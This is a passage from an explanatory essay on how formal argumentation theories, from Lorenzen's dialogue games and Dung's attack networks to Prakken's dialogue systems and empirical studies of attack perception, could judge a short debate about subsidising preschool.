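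Hodges seems to have accepted part of this. In 2010 he still called Lorenzen's own games "a paradigm example of obfuscation", but he listed the games of Krabbe and others as successful models of rational dialogue. He continued to reject the idea that such games give logical validity a new foundation, but a judge of debates doesn't need that foundation.

Krabbe's account still doesn't settle who won the preschool exchange. Ana would have won by his second standard if she had met every challenge Ben could think of, but she didn't answer move E, and Ben might have raised more objections with more time. Ben didn't exhaust Ana's arguments either, since she ended with a new reason. He also conceded very little that she could use against him. From move E onwards, both had a claim to defend, which Krabbe says is more complicated than the situations Lorenzen's theory covers.

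### Asserting something and owing a reason

The philosopher Mathieu Marion answered Hodges in 2009 by drawing on Michael Dummett's and Robert Brandom's theories of assertion, since he thought Lorenzen's own attempt to ground the rules in everyday life ran into difficulties. On Brandom's view, to assert something is to commit yourself to giving reasons for it if someone asks. Lorenzen's attacks then correspond to a right to ask for reasons, and his defences to a duty to give them. A player who wins has given a justification for her assertion by defending it against an opponent.

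*Dialogical Insights on Structural Rules* (Rahman, 2022) reports an everyday example of the same pattern from the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf. A five-year-old tells his mother that he can swim. She says, "Oh, show me!", and he swims. Martin-Löf derives two rules from cases like this. A hearer may question an assertion, and the speaker must then do what the assertion committed him to. Rahman stresses that a speaker can know how to meet these obligations without having a winning strategy. He thinks Hodges overlooks this because Hodges considers the games only at the level of strategies.

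Marion's proposal explains why Ana owed Ben a reason. She asserted that children who attend preschool do better at school, he questioned her evidence in move B, and she gave a reason in move C. The proposal also explains why Ben has a duty to support his claim about primary schools, although Ana never asked him to. He took on that duty by making the claim, and he would have failed in it if she had asked and he had said nothing.

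The proposal doesn't explain who won. The boy settles the matter by swimming, but nothing Ana does in the debate can settle whether the city should subsidise preschool. She can only offer reasons, and the duty to give a reason doesn't determine how good it has to be. If Ben thinks a lottery study with a fading gain is too weak, he will say that she hasn't met her obligation, and Ana will say that she has. The proposal also leaves open whether she owed a reply to move E. She had the right to ask Ben for his reasons, but whether she had a duty to answer him depends on whether his claim counts against hers.

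Dutilh Novaes offers another reply to Hodges by treating a deduction as a dialogue between a Prover and a Skeptic. The Skeptic grants the premises and questions any step that doesn't clearly follow, so she has the intelligible job of checking that the proof is compelling. Rahman objects that this approach takes its rules of inference from an existing proof system and adds the dialogue as an interpretation. The more serious limit for a judge is that Ana and Ben disagree mostly about evidence and priorities, where a Skeptic has no agreed rules of inference to check against.

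Woods (2013), in *Ancestor Worship in The Logic of Games*, is not sure what Hodges is asking. Alfred Tarski defined truth without thinking of himself as playing a game, yet nobody would say that his work lacked an intelligible motive. Woods decides that the serious question is why a logician should prefer games to other methods. Marion had suggested that ancient Greek debate holds part of the answer, and Woods sets out to test this on Aristotle. His question suits a logician choosing a method, but Hodges's original question is more useful to someone who has watched Ana and Ben, because Hodges asks what a winner has done.

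### Giving conversations their own winning conditions

A different approach starts from what the speakers want. In *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts*, Asher, Paul and Venant (2016) study conversations in which people can't assume their interests coincide, such as political debates and cross-examinations. They treat such a conversation as a game and a speaker's goal as her winning condition.

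In their simplest example, two candidates for an academic job have a joint interview. Candidate A has proved an important theorem and knows she will get the job if she mentions it at any point. Each way the interview could go is a sequence of contributions from the two candidates. Candidate A's winning set, W, contains every sequence in which she mentions the theorem at least once, and she wins exactly when the actual interview is in W. Her winning strategy is to mention the theorem on her first turn, because nothing candidate B says afterwards can take the interview out of W.

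Other goals are harder to achieve. A prosecutor asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. Bronston wanted to suggest that he had never had a personal account, without saying whether he had. The physicist Richard Feynman reportedly opened lectures by asking his students what to discuss, then steered their answers towards the lecture he had prepared. Bill Clinton wanted the 1992 presidential campaign to keep returning to the economy.

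| Speaker | What happens in every conversation in the winning set | What a finite stretch of talk can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | She mentions the theorem at least once. | A win, as soon as she mentions it |
| Bronston | He suggests that he had no account and never answers directly. | A loss, as soon as he answers directly |
| Feynman | The talk reaches his topic and stays there. | Neither, because the students can change the subject and he can change it back |
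| Clinton | The talk returns to the economy again and again. | Neither, because it always has to return once more |

Candidate A needs one good moment, while Bronston has to stay careful as long as the questions continue. Asher and colleagues use such differences to compare how complex goals are and what strategies they require.

The last column makes sense only if a conversation can continue indefinitely, and Asher and colleagues model conversations as infinite games. Real conversations end, but people usually can't foresee who will speak last. If they could, the last speaker might as well refuse to cooperate, since nobody could punish her for it afterwards. The other speaker would foresee this and refuse a turn earlier, and so on back to the beginning, until neither had a reason to say anything. Ana and Ben have a fixed amount of time, so this part of the model fits them less well than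 it fits an election campaign.

The speakers choose their own goals, but an abstract scorer, which Asher and colleagues call the Jury, decides whether they have reached them. In court the Jury is the actual jury, and in a televised debate it is the electorate. Speakers choose goals that they think they can defend against their opponents and that the Jury will favour. Asher and colleagues assume that the Jury is unbiased, rational and competent in the speakers' language, and, for most of the analysis, that only one speaker can convince it.

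The 1988 debate between the American vice-presidential candidates Dan Quayle and Lloyd Bentsen shows how much an analyst has to assume to say who won. Asked about his experience, Quayle said he had as much in Congress as Jack Kennedy had when he ran for president. Bentsen replied that he had known Kennedy, and told him, "Senator, you're no Jack Kennedy." Asher and colleagues say that Quayle's winning condition was "probably" to suggest the comparison without being criticized for it. Quayle lost by that condition, but he never announced it, and if he only wanted to bring up Kennedy's name, he succeeded. The electorate, which Asher and colleagues treat as the Jury for this debate, made him vice president a month later, although it was voting on much more than this exchange.

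Ana and Ben haven't announced their goals either. Suppose Ana wanted to give a reason for the subsidy that Ben left unanswered, and Ben wanted to make a claim that Ana left unanswered. Ana did so in move F and Ben in move E, so the exchange is in both their winning sets. A win-lose game doesn't allow this, because no sequence may be a win for both players. Someone has to choose two goals that exclude each other, and the transcript doesn't determine which two.

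Goals can also be too easy. If Ben's goal was only to mention primary schools, he reached it without giving any reasons, and it would be strange to say that he therefore won the debate. The job candidate's goal was equally modest, but it was sensible because the people hiring wanted someone who had proved that theorem. Ben can't be sure that mentioning primary schools will help him, because that depends on whether his judge counts the remark as an attack on the subsidy.

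## Deciding what counts as an attack

An attack is a move that, if it stands, counts against one of the other side's arguments. Move E is an attack only if Ben's claim about primary schools is an objection to the subsidy rather than a separate proposal. A judge has to decide which it is before deciding whether Ana's silence about it matters.

Some critical remarks clearly aren't attacks. Ben could have asked Ana why she thinks children who attend preschool do better, or why better results would justify spending public money. Either question would require her to say more, but neither contains a reason against what she said, and she would lose nothing if she had a good answer. A counter-argument gives her something to overcome even if her own reasons are good, and Ben has to defend it if she challenges it. Remarks about the speaker are harder to classify. "You have never set foot in a preschool"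 counts against Ana's argument only if it relies on her word, and in move A her argument relies on a study.

In *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, Prakken (2001) separates questions from counter-arguments in an earlier version of the dialogue about Paul's car. He labels Olga's "Why is your car safer?" a request for grounds, and her remark about airbags expanding without cause a counter-argument. He then removes the questions and concessions, which leaves four arguments, two from each side. If Ana and Ben's dialogue were treated the same way, Ben's moves B and D would remain, because each gives a fact that weakens what Ana has just said. It is unclear whether move E would remain, since Ben gives no reason for it.

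### Conclusion, step and premise

Counter-arguments differ in what they target. A rebuttal argues for the opposite conclusion. An undercutter, an idea from the philosopher John Pollock, gives a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises. An underminer argues against one of the premises.

| Attack | Target | Example against move A |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | the conclusion | The city should not subsidise preschool, because it would have to close its libraries to pay for it. |
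| Undercutter | the step from premise to conclusion | The study followed only families who chose to enrol. |
| Underminer | the premise | Children who attend do no better, because this year's tests found no difference. |

The undercutter in the table is Ben's move B. It does not dispute Ana's premise, but if preschool did not cause the better results, paying for more places might achieve nothing. *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) gives a purer example. One person cites the European Phonetics Centre's claim that an encyclopedia is full of errors, and another replies that the centre is not a serious scientific institution. The encyclopedia may still be full of errors, but the centre's claim is no longer a reason to think so.

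Move D could be an undercutter or an underminer. Ben accepts that the lottery study found a gain but adds that the gain had faded by age ten. If Ana's premise is only that children gain at first, D undercuts the step from that gain to the subsidy. If her premise is that children do better throughout their schooling, D undermines the premise. Her words fit both readings, and D counts against C either way.

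The type of attack often determines its direction. In ASPIC+, a widely used framework for building arguments out of premises and rules, two arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other unless one is stronger. An undercutter attacks in one direction only. For example, Ben's remark about the families gives a reason to doubt Ana's inference, which gives no reason to doubt his remark.

*A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) distinguishes an attack from a defeat, which is an attack that succeeds. An ordinary rebuttal or underminer succeeds only if it is not weaker than the part of the argument it targets, whereas an undercutter succeeds regardless of strength. In the car dialogue, Paul answers the newspaper reports with a scientific study and adds that studies are more reliable than newspapers. If they are, Olga's argument still attacks his but doesn't defeat it.

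### Networks of attacks

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a theory of arguments that considers only which ones attack which, regardless of their content. Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, defines a network of arguments as a pair (*Ar*, *att*), where *Ar* is a finite set of arguments and *att* is a set of ordered pairs of them. If (B, A) is in *att*, then B attacks A. For the preschool exchange, *Ar* contains the six moves, and *att* contains (B, A), (D, C) and any other pairs the judge adds.

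Dung's theory takes the attacks as given. This lets the same mathematics cover lawsuits, medical advice and preschool, but somebody first has to decide which moves attack which. Two judges who draw different arrows between the same six moves can get different results, and the theory provides no way to determine whose arrows are right.

Once the arrows are in place, each argument gets one of three labels:

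- An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out. An argument without attackers is therefore in.
- An argument is *out* if at least one of its attackers is in.
- An argument is *undecided* if none of its attackers is in, but not all of them are out.

Several labellings can meet these conditions. If two arguments attack each other and have no other attackers, either can be in while the other is out, or both can be undecided. The grounded labelling is the one that meets the conditions with the fewest arguments in, so here it leaves both undecided. Every network has exactly one grounded labelling.

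A judge can label the arguments by hand. She marks every argument without attackers as "in" and everything those arguments attack as "out". She then marks as "in" any argument whose attackers are all out, marks whatever it attacks as "out", and repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining arguments are undecided.

### A discussion game with the same results

Caminada also describes a game between a proponent and an opponent that gives the same results as the grounded labelling. The game has four moves. In the table, X and Y stand for any arguments in the network.

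| Move | Player | Meaning | When the player may make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTB(X) | Proponent | X has to be the case | As the opening move, or when X attacks the argument the opponent has just put forward |
| CB(Y) | Opponent | Y can be the case | When Y attacks the proponent's latest argument that the opponent has not conceded |
| CONCEDE(X) | Opponent | X has to be the case after all | When the opponent has retracted every attacker of X |
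| RETRACT(Y) | Opponent | Y cannot be the case after all | When the opponent has conceded an attacker of Y |

The opponent must concede or retract as soon as the rules allow it, before either player makes any other move. The discussion ends when no move remains, or when an argument comes up for a second time in an HTB or CB move, because the discussion would be circular or the proponent would be contradicting himself. The proponent wins if the opponent has conceded the opening argument. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

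Suppose C attacks B and F attacks D. Ana opens with HTB(A), and Ben replies with CB(B). Ana answers with HTB(C), Ben replies with CB(D), and Ana answers with HTB(F). Since F has no attackers, Ben has to concede it. He must then retract D, concede C, retract B and concede A, so Ana wins after ten moves.

In Lorenzen's game, the proponent can win a single play because the opponent chose badly. In Caminada's game, a single win shows that the opening argument is in, because the opponent concedes an argument only after retracting everything that attacks it. A loss does not show that the opening argument isn't in, since the proponent may have picked a bad reply, but he has a winning strategy whenever it is in.

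Ben has to concede in this game because of how the arrows are drawn. In a real debate, he could object that parents going out to work has nothing to do with whether test scores fade, so F does not attack D. The game has no move for that objection, and a judge has to consider it before play begins.

### Eight ways to draw the arrows

Take it as fixed that B attacks A and D attacks C. That leaves three choices.

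Strictly speaking, C does not attack B, because the first study still followed only families who chose to enrol. But the lottery study is a good answer to the doubt that Ben based on this.

It is unclear whether F attacks D. Ana says "even if scores fade", so she isn't denying that they do. But she may still be attacking the conclusion Ben wants to draw from D, presumably that the subsidy isn't worth paying for.

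E attacks all of Ana's arguments if the city can afford only one of the two policies, but Ben hasn't said that it can't afford both. If it can, E is compatible with everything Ana has put forward. Ben also gives no reason for E. E can still be in the network because ASPIC+ counts a premise on its own as an argument, though a stricter judge could refuse to count it.

Three yes-or-no choices give eight possible codings. For now, we assume that if E attacks Ana's arguments, they do not attack it back. The last row of the table covers four codings, because the other two choices make no difference there.

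| C attacks B | F attacks D | E attacks A, C and F | In | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | B, D, E, F | A, C |
| yes | no | no | B, D, E, F | A, C |
| no | yes | no | B, C, E, F | A, D |
| yes | yes | no | A, C, E, F | B, D |
| yes or no | yes or no | yes | B, D, E | A, C, F |

If C does not attack B, then B has no attackers, so B is in and A is out. If F does not attack D, then D is in and C is out, so C can't defend A even if it attacks B. Ana's opening argument, A, is therefore in only if both replies count as attacks and E does not, because nothing in the table attacks E. This happens in only one of the eight codings, the one in which Ana won the discussion game.

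This doesn't make her chances one in eight, because the codings are not equally plausible. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2017) describes the constellation approach, which handles this kind of uncertainty by giving each possible network a probability and adding up the probabilities of the networks where a given argument is in. Let *c*, *f* and *e* be the probabilities that C attacks B, that F attacks D, and that E attacks Ana's arguments. If the three choices are independent, the probability that A is in is *c* × *f* × (1 − *e*). A judge who puts *c* at 0.8 and both *f* and *e* at 0.5 gets 0.2.

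The debate is about whether the city should subsidise preschool, so the opening argument may also be the wrong thing to ask about. C and F can count as arguments for the subsidy too, one from the lottery study and one from parents' work. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) accepts a statement if at least one argument for it is in, treats it as undecided if none is in but at least one is undecided, and otherwise rejects it.

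Under this rule, only the choice about E matters. In the four codings where E is not an attack, F has no attackers and is in, so the judge accepts the claim. In the other four, E attacks all of Ana's arguments, so they are all out and the judge rejects the claim. The probability that the claim succeeds is 1 − *e*, or 0.5 for the judge above.

In three of the eight codings, the opening argument fails but the claim survives. Two judges could therefore draw the same arrows and still disagree about how Ana did, because one asks whether her first argument held up and the other asks whether she ended with a good argument for the subsidy. The second question seems closer to what people want to know, although a judge scoring Ana's skill might care that she had to abandon her original reason.

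### When move E and Ana's arguments attack each other

The one-way arrows from E favor Ben. If E attacks Ana's arguments at all, it is because the city should spend the money on primary schools and therefore not on preschool. Her arguments support spending it on preschool. These conclusions are opposite, so in ASPIC+ the two sides attack each other unless one is stronger.

With arrows in both directions, four codings remain:

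- If F does not attack D, then B and D are in, A and C are out, and E and F are undecided, whether or not C attacks B.
- If F attacks D but C does not attack B, then B is in, A is out, and the other four are undecided.
- If F attacks D and C attacks B, all six arguments are undecided.

Ana never has an argument that is in, but F is always undecided, so her claim is undecided in all four codings.

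A judge can avoid this result by ranking the arguments. If she thinks E is stronger than everything Ana has said, she is back to the one-way arrows and rejects the claim. If she thinks F is stronger than E, then E's attack on F fails. F has no other attacker, so it is in and she accepts the claim. Her decision about whether one remark attacks another now depends on how much good the money would do in each place. Ben gave no evidence about that, and Ana didn't discuss it.

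In the discussion game, neither side can win this conflict as proponent. Suppose Ana opens with F, and Ben replies that E can be the case. If she repeats F, the discussion ends without a concession. If she tries A or C instead, Ben can put forward E again, which also ends it. If Ben opens with E, Ana replies with F, and his only argument against F is E itself. The result therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, that is, on who loses if a point is left unsettled. Caminada gives it to the proponent.

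He contrasts this with another game, which tests whether an argument *can* be accepted instead of whether it *has to be*. One player defends a position, and the other tries to question him into a contradiction, much as Socrates did. F passes this easier test because it attacks its only attacker, E. E also passes because it attacks A, C and F in return. So a reasonable judge may side with Ana or with Ben, but under this network she doesn't have to side with either.

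### Whether people see the attacks that theory assigns

If people reliably agreed about which remarks attack which, a judge could settle the open arrows by asking a few people. Cramer and Guillaume tested part of this with 27 undergraduates at the University of Luxembourg, each paid ten euros for about an hour's work. The researchers prepared 150 pairs of short arguments and gave each student 50 pairs. Students marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The researchers interpreted accepting one argument and rejecting the other as a one-way attack, and marking both undecided as a mutual attack.

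In a separate study, 14 experts in formal argumentation marked the attacks they saw in 17 larger sets of arguments. The table gives the percentage of judgements that matched what ASPIC+ predicts, for most types of conflict in the two studies.

| Conflict | Prediction | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite conclusions, neither argument stronger | mutual | 65% | 86% |
| One argument's conclusion denies the other's premise | mutual | 69% | 52% |
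| One argument questions the other's source | one-way | 77% | 65% |
| One argument denies a general rule that the other uses | one-way | 81% | 86% |
| Opposite conclusions, one from newer research | one-way | 56% | 36% |
| The same, but the newer research also corrects mistakes in the older | one-way | 83% | 89% |
| No conflict | no attack | 83% | 98% |

The majority agreed with the theory in every row except one. Experts mostly saw a mutual attack between older and newer research, and Cramer and Guillaume suggest that experts don't think a later date alone makes a source stronger. When the newer study was also said to correct mistakes in the older one, nearly all the experts' judgements favoured the newer study. A debater can therefore make the direction of an attack much clearer with a few words. If Ana had said that the lottery study was designed to remove the problem Ben described, more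 judges would probably count C as an attack on B.

The experts were least sure about attacks on a premise. In one pair of arguments, one person argues that Cody flies because he is a bird, and another replies that Cody is not a bird because he is a rabbit. A rival framework to ASPIC+ treats the reply as a one-way attack on the premise. In ASPIC+ the attack is mutual, because "Cody is a bird" is an argument in its own right and contradicts the reply. Experts chose the mutual attack in 52 percent of their judgements about such pairs and the one-way attack in 42 percent. This disagreement also affects earlier experiments on whether people accept reinstatement, which were based on the assumption that such attacks are one-way.

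The students' results are weaker evidence about ordinary viewers than the percentages suggest. Before the students began, Cramer and Guillaume showed them examples of a mutual attack, a one-way attack and no attack, with the right answer to each. They also told the students to ignore their own knowledge and to accept every argument unless the other one gave a reason against it. The results show that people can apply these distinctions to short, explicit arguments after some instruction. People watching a debate get no such instruction, and the arguments they hear are often less explicit.

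The row most relevant to move E covers pairs of arguments with opposite conclusions, neither stronger than the other. Most students and experts saw a mutual attack in those pairs. This supports drawing arrows in both directions between E and Ana's arguments, but only if the judge has already decided that the city can't afford both policies. The study doesn't show how to decide that, because the arguments in each pair openly contradicted each other.

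Polberg and Hunter used something closer to a real debate. They recruited people online to read a dialogue between two speakers in five steps and say at each step how the later statements related to the earlier ones. Participants could call a statement a good or somewhat good reason for or against another, related in a way they couldn't specify, or unrelated. The two dialogues, both about flu vaccines, each had 40 sets of responses. These came from 69 people, 11 of whom did both dialogues. They kept only participants who did well enough on tests of language, attention and comprehension, which excluded about half of the 156 entries.

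In the dialogue about hospital staff, the first speaker claims that staff do not need flu shots. The second replies that it would be good for them to get the shot because they are exposed to the virus a lot. The first says a mask is enough because the virus is only airborne, and the second says it also spreads by touch. The first then objects that the vaccine causes flu, and the second replies that it only has side effects that people mistake for flu.

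Polberg and Hunter wrote the dialogue with a small set of attacks in mind. At most half of the 40 participants identified all of the intended attacks at any one step, and only 30 percent did at the last step. Only 7 participants identified all of them at every step. At the first step, 18 people marked the point about exposure as a reason against the claim that staff don't need the shot, and another 18 marked it as a reason for that claim. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to initial confusion, because most participants marked it as an attack later.

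Participants did much better at noticing that two statements were related than at saying how. The wording of the question may have contributed to this. Someone who rejects the claim that the vaccine causes flu might not call it a "good reason" against anything, even though the speaker plainly meant it as an attack. Participants judged only how later statements affected earlier ones, so they had no way to report a mutual attack, and the study can't show whether people would treat a remark like E as part of one.

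Many participants also marked more links than the researchers had intended. They treated the point about touch as a reason against the opening claim, although it directly answers only the point about masks, and they treated the point about masks as support for the opening claim. The first four statements in this dialogue form the same chain as moves A to D when C attacks B, so judges like these would probably count D, Ben's remark about the fading gain, against A as well as C. That extra attack wouldn't change any result in the table of eight codings, because A is in under only one of them, and there D is out, so its attack has no effect.

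The support links might make more difference. Networks like Dung's contain only attacks, but Polberg and Hunter take their results as evidence for networks that also record support. For Ana, recording support means counting C and F as reasons for the subsidy as well as replies to Ben. Her claim then survives in four of the eight codings, while her opening argument survives in one. People who hear the debate this way would view her case more favorably than a judge who looks only at move A.

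Polberg and Hunter found that the most common set of answers rarely came from more than half the participants, and that answers varied more as the dialogue went on. Some participants also relied on knowledge that neither speaker had mentioned. A judge who knows that the city has a fixed education budget would do the same with move E, because she would see a conflict that Ben never stated.

### Leaving the arrows to a language model

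Bowers and colleagues have built a system that divides this work between a language model and a conventional program. A user types a statement in plain English, and the model translates it into a formal fact, assumption or rule. A second request to a model produces notes on possible mistakes, and the user decides whether to accept the translation. The program then constructs the arguments, works out the attacks from the formal statements and computes the grounded labelling, so the model never directly decides whether one argument attacks another.

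One of the program's built-in examples is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over who owned a baseball. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then he normally did. Another rule makes an exception if his testimony was inconsistent, and the program treats that exception as an undercutter. The whole case has 77 arguments and 24 attacks. Anyone who starts from the same rules will get the same attacks, whereas the participants who read about flu vaccines did not all identify the same ones.

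The disagreement can return when a model translates plain English into a formal statement. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that a plain-English statement doesn't have a unique formal version, and that the model may propose different ones on different runs. Before they allow a model into their system, it has to pass every test case each time they repeat it. The tests check whether the model's translations match the operation the researchers expected and whether it reports the program's labels correctly, so somebody must already have decided which translation is right.

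Ana's last move, F, shows how much can depend on this step. Suppose a user has entered Ben's move D as the rule that if a gain fades, it normally doesn't justify a subsidy. The model could translate F, "Even if scores fade, parents can go out to work", as an exception to that rule, and the program would then find that F undercuts D. It could also translate F as a separate reason for the subsidy, which leaves D standing. Both translations are reasonable. If C attacks B and E attacks nothing, A is in with the first translation and out with the second.

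## Deciding whether an attack has been answered

Judges who agree about which remarks are attacks can still disagree about whether the other side answered them. A defence is a move that removes or answers an attack on one's own argument. When Ben objects in move B that the study followed only families who chose to enrol, Ana could deny it, explain why it makes no difference, or offer better evidence. She could also say something only vaguely related, and some listeners would count that as an answer.

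### Defending a claim in a critical discussion

The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed an ideal model of how two people can resolve a difference of opinion by argument. This model, called a critical discussion, is part of their wider theory, pragma-dialectics. A protagonist defends a standpoint, and an antagonist doubts it. The model has 15 rules. Visser based a small dialogue game mainly on rules 6 to 13 in *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014). In this game, the protagonist gives only one argument, and the antagonist may question it but may not argue for the opposite view.

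The players must have agreed on several things before they start:

- which standpoint is in dispute, who defends it and who doubts it
- a list of starting points, which are statements that both accept
- a way to check whether a premise really supports the standpoint
- the rules of the game, including taking turns

The protagonist opens by giving a premise. The antagonist can accept the argument, challenge the premise, or challenge the step from the premise to the standpoint. If he challenges the premise, the players check whether it is on their list. If he challenges the step, they apply their agreed test. If either check fails, the antagonist's attack succeeds. The protagonist must then retract the argument, and the antagonist has conclusively attacked the standpoint.

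The antagonist can challenge both the premise and the step, in either order, and needs only one challenge to succeed. Nobody may make the same move twice, so once the premise and the step have both passed, he has to accept the argument, and the protagonist has conclusively defended the standpoint.

Whether a defence or an attack is conclusive here depends on what the players agreed. A defence can be conclusive even if one of the shared starting points is false. A conclusive attack shows that the argument failed, but the standpoint may still be right.

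Suppose Ana and Ben had agreed that a study can support a policy only if it assigned places by lottery. Ben challenges the step in move A, Ana's first study fails the test, and she loses. If she had opened with the lottery study from move C, she would have passed. She loses only because Visser's game doesn't allow her a second argument, a restriction he adopted for simplicity. Visser's thesis, *A dialogue game for critical discussion* (2016), extends the game to standpoints with several arguments.

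In fact, Ana and Ben agreed on none of this. If their list of starting points is empty, every premise that Ben challenges fails, so he wins however good Ana's evidence is. Visser assumes that the list has at least one entry, but an irrelevant entry wouldn't help Ana. If Ben challenges a step, as he does in move B, the game can't produce a result without an agreed test for steps. They could stop to debate what makes a study good enough, but they would need shared standards for that debate too.

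In practice the judge supplies the missing standards. One judge may trust only lottery studies, while another accepts a large survey that accounts for family income. They will reach different verdicts on move B without either of them misapplying a rule.

### Working out who is ahead

Debates rarely end with a concession. Prakken (2005) points out in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* that a player could avoid losing by refusing to concede until the other player got tired. He therefore proposes a rule for determining who is winning at any point in a dialogue.

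In his system, every move after the first must either attack or surrender to one earlier move by the other side. He counts "why?" as an attack, although a question gives no reason against anything, because a claim has no defence until its proponent answers. A move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". Otherwise it is out. The proponent is ahead when the first move is in; otherwise the opponent is ahead.

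When Paul claims that his car is safe, he is ahead. Olga asks why, and she is ahead until he mentions the airbag. Prakken describes this as a burden to attack that passes from one player to the other. Unlike the grounded labelling, his rule never leaves a move undecided, because every reply responds to one earlier move and a judge can start with the moves that nobody attacked and work backwards.

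The table applies the rule to the preschool exchange, on the assumption that F is a reply to D.

| After move | It replies to | Ahead if E attacks A | Ahead if the judge sets E aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (opening move) | Ana | Ana |
| B | A | Ben | Ben |
| C | B | Ana | Ana |
| D | C | Ben | Ben |
| E | A | Ben | Ben |
| F | D | Ben | Ana |

F defeats D, which restores C, and C defeats B. But if E is an attack on A, Ana never answered it, and Ben finishes ahead.

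Strictly speaking, Prakken's rules don't let Ben attack an argument with a bare claim. He would have to turn E into an argument, for instance that the city should not subsidise preschool because the money would do more good in primary schools. Ana could then have asked why it would do more good there. E would then have been out until Ben answered, and he had no turn left, so Ana would have finished ahead without giving any evidence about primary schools.

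Prakken also observes that players may postpone a reply, sometimes indefinitely. For instance, Olga never had to defend her newspaper reports because Paul had no answer to her point about speed. Ben is in a similar position on move A. If E stands, A is out whatever happens to D, so Ben could have ignored F even if he had had another turn.

Some dialogue systems require each player to respond at once to whatever the other has just said. Prakken thinks the choice of rule should depend on the setting. Strict rules save time when it is short, while looser rules let people explore alternatives and return to earlier points. If the debaters adopted no strict rule, a judge shouldn't mark someone down for answering late. She has to wait until the end and then ask whether the missing reply was still needed.

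The rule depends on what counts as a legal reply. Prakken requires a counter-argument to defeat its target according to an underlying logic, so a vaguely related remark would not change who is ahead. Debates between people have no such requirement. Even in Prakken's system, each new "why?" puts the other player behind until she answers it, so a judge who only counted replies would reward endless questions.

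### Replacing a reason and shifting ground

In move C, Ana replaces her first study instead of defending it. The new study supports the same premise and avoids Ben's objection, so a judge who is interested in whether preschool helps children has no reason to penalise her. But Ana can't then claim that two studies support her, because she hasn't answered the objection to the first.

A judge who is scoring skill may take a harsher view of a debater who offers ten studies and abandons each one as soon as her opponent finds a flaw, because she leaves all the checking to him. If she offers an eleventh study, it may still be sound, and the judge has to assess it on its merits. But the judge also has good reason to doubt how careful she is.

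Ana is still defending the same claim in move F, although she changes the kind of benefit from school results to parents' work. People often call this shifting ground, and it can sound like cheating, but a policy can have more than one good reason behind it. If she had ended by defending a subsidy for poor families only, she would have replaced her claim with a narrower one, and Ben could fairly say that she had given up the original.

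The ambiguity of "even if scores fade" matters because a player in Prakken's system can't take back a surrender. If Ana has conceded that the fading gain defeats her lottery study, she loses C, and with it her only answer to B. She then has to rely on parents' work alone. Ben had no turn left to ask what she meant, so the judge has to decide. The more natural reading seems to be that Ana grants the point only for the sake of argument.

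F also came too late for anyone to test. Ana gives no evidence that parents would work more, and Ben might have had a good reply. A reason that has survived objections deserves more confidence than one that nobody has challenged, even though Prakken's rule marks both as in.

### Leaving a point unanswered

A dropped argument is one the other side never answered. In many forms of competitive debate, judges let a dropped argument stand, though they still have to decide how much it is worth. This stops judges from supplying answers the debaters didn't give, and it forces debaters to listen to each other. Under this convention, Ben's point about primary schools stands because Ana didn't answer it.

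Other people think a weak point needs no reply. Ben gave no reason for E, and stating a bare claim takes a few seconds while refuting it may take minutes. If every unanswered claim were accepted, a debater could win by making more claims than anyone had time to answer.

The Canadian philosophers Ralph Johnson and Trudy Govier have debated how far the duty to reply extends. Johnson holds that an argument needs both premises that support a conclusion and what he calls a dialectical tier, in which the arguer deals with objections and alternative positions. *Why the dialectical tier is an epistemic animal* quotes his definition from 2000 and his requirement that the arguer "address standard objections". Johnson requires this because he thinks the purpose of argument is rational persuasion. Some people will always look at the same evidence and disagree, and an arguer can't persuade them rationally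 while ignoring their views.

Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, approves of much of this. Premises can be reasonable to accept and support a conclusion well even if that conclusion is false. Someone else may therefore have an equally good argument for a different conclusion. Ana could have a good case for preschool while Ben has a good case for primary schools, and neither would know which case was better until they compared the two.

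Govier also cites the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about the causes of school failure, unemployment and reoffending by former prisoners. Half of them could not state an objection to their own view. One person, asked what someone who disagreed might say, replied, "I think they'll say the same thing I would say." If people had a duty to answer objections, those who could not think of any would have to look for them.

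But the duty might never end. Ana's reply to an objection is itself an argument, so if every argument needs replies to objections, her reply needs them too, and so do those replies. Johnson, in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), quotes Govier's description of the result as "a staircase that mounts forever". Govier also thinks there are too many objections to realistically expect an arguer to answer them all, and says that we have to pick out the ones that merit a reply.

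Govier's own solution is to separate a main argument from the supplementary arguments that answer objections to it. She also distinguishes offering an argument from making a full case, so a person can offer a complete argument without answering any objections, although a full case would require some answers. This stops the regress if only the main argument needs replies to objections. In a debate, though, the opponent can also attack the supplementary arguments, as Ben does when he responds to Ana's lottery study by pointing out that the gain fades.

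Johnson has agreed that nobody must answer every objection, but he regards an argument that answers none as unfinished. His word "standard" already limits which objections must be answered, and Finocchiaro (2007), in *Commentary on Ralph H. Johnson*, reports that Johnson later formulated three principles for handling objections, the first of which concerns their strength. Strength is a sensible criterion because, as *Responding To Objections* (2006) puts it, a stronger objection is a better test of the argument. The duty could also be limited by what the audience expects, so that an arguer has to answer the objections her listeners already have in mind. Either limit would end the series of objections and replies in practice, but people can disagree about which objections are strong and what an audience expects.

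A debate limits the duty more crudely, since Ana mainly has to answer what Ben says before time runs out. She can't excuse her silence about E by saying that nobody could anticipate every objection, because Ben raised E and she had a turn to respond. Johnson's standard would have required her to address E even if Ben hadn't raised it, because spending the same money on older children is an obvious alternative to her proposal, whether or not it counts as an attack on her arguments.

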